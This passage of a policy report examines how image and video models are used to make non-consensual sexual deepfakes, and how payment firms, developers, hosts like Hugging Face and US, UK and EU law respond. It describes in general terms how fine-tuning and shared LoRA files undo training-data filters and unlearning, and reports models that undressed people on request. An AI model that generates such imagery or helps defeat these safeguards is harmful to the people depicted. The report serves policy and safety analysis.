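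The study does not separately estimate the effect of Civitai's ban, which came more than three weeks after the House vote. It does show that posting on these websites didn't collapse once the ban was in force. That is unsurprising, at least on 4chan, where most requests seemed to concern private individuals. Posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, and Civitai would rarely have had models of them.

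A fair test of the ban would compare celebrities whose models disappeared with similar celebrities whose models were still easy to get, counting the sexual deepfakes of each group before and after May 2025. None of these studies did that. The ban clearly made likeness models harder to find for people who relied on Civitai's search page, and it probably prevented some casual abuse, though how much is unknown.

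### Should payment firms decide?

The case for using payment firms is that Civitai banned its likeness models within a month of the first new rules, after years of criticism had failed to persuade it. Medeiros and colleagues list payment processors and the sites that host models and files among the places where regulators could usefully apply more pressure.

But the same pressure also affected a good deal of lawful material. Civitai's April rules treated pictures of fictional adults in nappies more harshly than models of real women, which the site only hid and demonetised. Those priorities make more sense for a company worried about its reputation than for anyone concerned with consent, because such a company has no particular reason to distinguish distasteful material from material that harms someone.

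People who sell lawful sexual content had complained for years about how payment companies treated them. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to Pornhub in 2020, and the American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers. One critic told 404 Media that sex workers who can't use the payment company Stripe end up using services that take a much larger share of their income.

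The process was also poor. The public never learned which processor had left Civitai or exactly what it had demanded, and Civitai had no warning that it would leave early. An artist who lost harmless fan art had nobody at the payment company to appeal to, and neither did a woman who wanted it to act sooner because her likeness had been on the site for two years.

Payment firms also have power only over sites that need them. Hugging Face makes its money from a much broader business, so payment firms would presumably find it harder to threaten over pornography. If Sogni is right that Civitai's adult site now accepts only cryptocurrency, the card companies that helped bring about the ban can't directly pressure that site to keep it.

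## What can developers, hosts and the law do about it?

Developers and hosts could act earlier than payment firms, which can act only once a site is taking money. A developer decides what to train an image model on and whether to release its weights, and a host decides which files and tools to offer. Lawmakers can require both to act early.

### What developers can do before release

A developer can filter the training data, since a model trained on little nudity generates it badly. Stable Diffusion's history is a rough test of this. Stability AI removed adult material from the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022, and after complaints seems to have allowed it again for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each generation and got at least 179,345 hits for the first, 128 for the second and 300,000 for SDXL.

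They acknowledge that other things may have contributed, such as changes in the model's design or users' preferences. Their counts of fine-tunes suggest that these mattered a lot. Version 1 had 37,075 sexual fine-tunes and version 2 had 186. But their reported ratios of sexual to other fine-tunes (0.49 and 0.20) imply that non-sexual ones also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930. So most people avoided version 2 for every purpose. Some said this was because it couldn't draw nudity, but others complained that it was bad at celebrities and artists' styles. Anyone who wanted sexual images could also keep using version 1, so the filter may not have reduced the total at all.

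Fine-tuning can also restore what a filter removed, and once one person shares the result, anyone can download it. Alibaba filtered Wan, a step its report describes in one sentence, but Wan still became a favourite for making sexual videos.

A second defence is unlearning, which means training the finished model to lose an ability. Kamachee and colleagues say most current methods are brittle, because an unusual prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring the ability back. Some newer methods resist this better. One they cite withstood fairly long retraining on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones.

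A developer can test how well such a defence works by attacking it with fine-tuning before release. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found no mention of such a test or of unlearning. They wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply.

Licences are the weakest of the three. Five of the ten models had licences that prohibited NCII, but two of those five, Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo, were among the four that the researchers singled out as disproportionately used for sexual content. A licence may give a developer grounds to ask a host to remove a file, but the developer can't see what people generate on their own computers. New terms also don't apply to earlier releases. Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit images in July 2025, but its older and more widely used models stayed under their earlier licences.

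### Do release choices shape misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue more broadly that developers who release capable video models with open weights and poor safeguards foreseeably contribute to abuse. Their main evidence is how often the ten models appeared in sexual and non-sexual parts of the web. On Reddit, Wan accounted for 40% of the search hits in three sexual forums and 16% in three non-sexual ones, which fits the claim. On Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos but also 91% of the others, so its lead there mostly reflects its general popularity.

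The researchers used sexual content as a stand-in for NCII because searching for NCII raises ethical and legal problems. Cui and colleagues' forum study, which attributed two-thirds of its deepfake videos to Wan, is more direct evidence that abusers favour an open-weight model. Neither study shows how much difference better safeguards would have made. Finding out would require comparing well-protected open models with poorly protected ones, and developers disclose too little for anyone to do that.

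Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't guarantee that people won't use it to make NCII either. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that xAI's closed video model was less tied to sexual content than Wan was, even though xAI deliberately allowed such content. The wave of NCII made with xAI's Grok image editor followed within weeks.

### What moderating a model involves

A moderator can decide whether a picture breaks the rules by looking at it, but a model is harder to judge because, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* explains, it is both a container of content and a tool.

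Models can memorise some of their training data. The paper argues that hosting a model that readily reproduces an illegal picture is much like hosting a compressed copy of that picture, and that a host that ignores a complaint could be liable. The law is less clear when a model produces something new from what it has learned, as a likeness model does with a face. European data protection law may apply, since it covers any information, accurate or not, that relates to an identifiable person. But the host usually can't see the training data, and the model file contains only numbers.

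Whether a model does harm depends on how people later use it, but a host has options between deleting it and ignoring it. In 2022 someone uploaded a language model to Hugging Face that had been trained on posts from 4chan's notoriously hateful politics board. The company's chief executive first suggested adding more warnings and keeping the file available, while disabling the page where visitors could try the model and the one-click deployment option. Hugging Face eventually blocked the model completely, but the initial suggestion is useful for NCII because it separates the decision to offer a file from the decision to run it for visitors.

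### The 2026 audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face also runs models for people. Its "Spaces" are pages, mostly built by users, where anyone can try a model in a web browser, often for free. Hugging Face provides the computing for Spaces, so it has roughly the same power over them that OctoML had over Civitai's generator.

AI Forensics, a technology watchdog, examined these pages in the summer of 2026 using three tests, described in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). For the first, it collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output for sexual content, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph. This method would miss any filtering done outside that code, for example on the servers of another company that a Space relies on.

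The second test avoids that problem. The researchers asked each of the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

For the third, they set up their own image-editing Spaces as decoys. For a week they logged what visitors submitted and returned an error message instead of an image. They collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about six in ten of all submissions) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women were the target in 95% of those cases. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or around fifty, concerned a minor. Recognisable people featured in only 3.6% of requests.

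An AI model sorted the submissions behind these figures, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand but published no error rate. They also couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real, so the 83% is not a measure of NCII.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is probably right for Spaces that are advertised that way, but the figure may be too high for image editing in general, because people can remove a background in plenty of ordinary apps and have more reason to try an unknown Space when those apps block their request. The researchers also recorded nothing that could identify users, so many of the submissions could have come from a few people rewording their requests after each error. Even if the true share were half as large, there would still be a strong reason to have filters.

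Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan cited both replies, based on reporting by WIRED, in a 30 July letter to the company published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

The company may have a point about filtering everything, because each Space runs its own code and there may be no single place where every prompt passes through in the same form. But Hugging Face could test the Spaces themselves. On 5 August, an update to the web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce NCII. The researchers had run it on Spaces and found some that could.

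A check like this would also flag general-purpose editors that most people use innocently, so it would make more sense to require a filter than to delete a flagged Space. Hugging Face would have to repeat the check whenever the code changed.

Hassan asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified and removed, and how someone could report a tool used to make NCII of them. She also asked whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, and what exactly had stopped it from doing so. She requested answers by 20 August.

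### Making, sharing and supplying

A law can target the person who makes a sexual deepfake, the person who shares it or the company that supplies the tool. The Take It Down Act, the main US federal law on these images, covers sharing. Platforms must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not prohibit making an image and keeping it, or releasing a model that can make one. Some states go further. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

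In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a specific offence since early 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such a deepfake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one, so the law now covers people who post requests on forums. In December 2025 the government announced that it would outlaw nudification tools.

The European Union has gone furthest in restricting the supply of deepfake tools. A 2024 directive already required member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them publicly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added to the AI Act a ban on AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent to that particular use. The ban has applied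 since 2 December 2026. It excludes cartoons and edits that leave intimate parts covered, such as putting a colleague in a bikini.

Companies may not supply a system intended for this purpose, nor one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and responding to reports of misuse. An app sold for undressing people is plainly banned, and a general image editor that undresses anyone on request and has no filter probably is too.

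Open-weight models are a harder case. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from the AI Act's prohibitions, as a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke shows. But a user can add somebody else's sexual LoRA to a base model that its developer filtered well. Adding the file takes almost no effort and training it takes much more, but the regulation doesn't specify whether either counts as a significant modification. A likeness model trained on clothed portraits may not be an "AI system" at all, since it does nothing on its own.

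It is also unclear who counts as the supplier of a Space that an anonymous user built and Hugging Face runs. The European Commission's guidelines may settle some of this, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban also applies to people who use a system to make NCII. However, the AI Act's rules for users exempt individuals whose activity is purely personal and non-professional. A man who makes a nude deepfake of his neighbour and shows nobody therefore seems to fall outside the ban, though national criminal law may still apply.

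Fines for breaking the AI Act ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which may not be much of a deterrent. The ban is a bigger threat to a company like xAI than to small operators that specialise in nudification.

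Small operators are also harder to catch. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU that supply systems there, but regulators still have to find them and collect fines from them. Going after the companies that bring them customers may be more effective. The Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

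The ban has critics among digital rights groups too. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it, and the Council and Parliament added it the following March. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but complains that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibitions. It also points out that European companies may still export systems that are banned at home.

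### The case for open models

None of these laws bans open weights, and there are good reasons not to ban them. Kamachee and colleagues, who take abuse seriously, argue that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outsiders study safety. Open models also spare artists and small firms from depending on a larger company. People can edit family photographs on their own computers without sending them to anyone, although the same privacy hides abuse. Adults can also make sexual images of themselves, which requires much the same capability from a model as making sexual images of someone else.

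Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles still put off casual users, many of whom are teenagers with little technical skill. They are replying to people who think safeguards are pointless because capable models are already available. As evidence, they cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while NCII has no legal substitute, but that difference may make obstacles more useful against NCII.

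Rules for developers have drawbacks. Academics and small companies find it harder to afford staged releases, in which a developer watches how people use a model before publishing the weights. If Maier is right, filtering also makes a model worse at drawing people.

Rules for hosting and promotion avoid most of these drawbacks. A site can offer a base model for download while refusing models of real people's likenesses made without their consent, and it can filter the generators it runs itself. It can also remove advertising and advice about sexual deepfakes. Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. Deleting those posts would not restrict artists or researchers.

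Such rules would do little to stop people who already have the files and a computer that can run them. For these people, the laws against making and sharing the images matter most.
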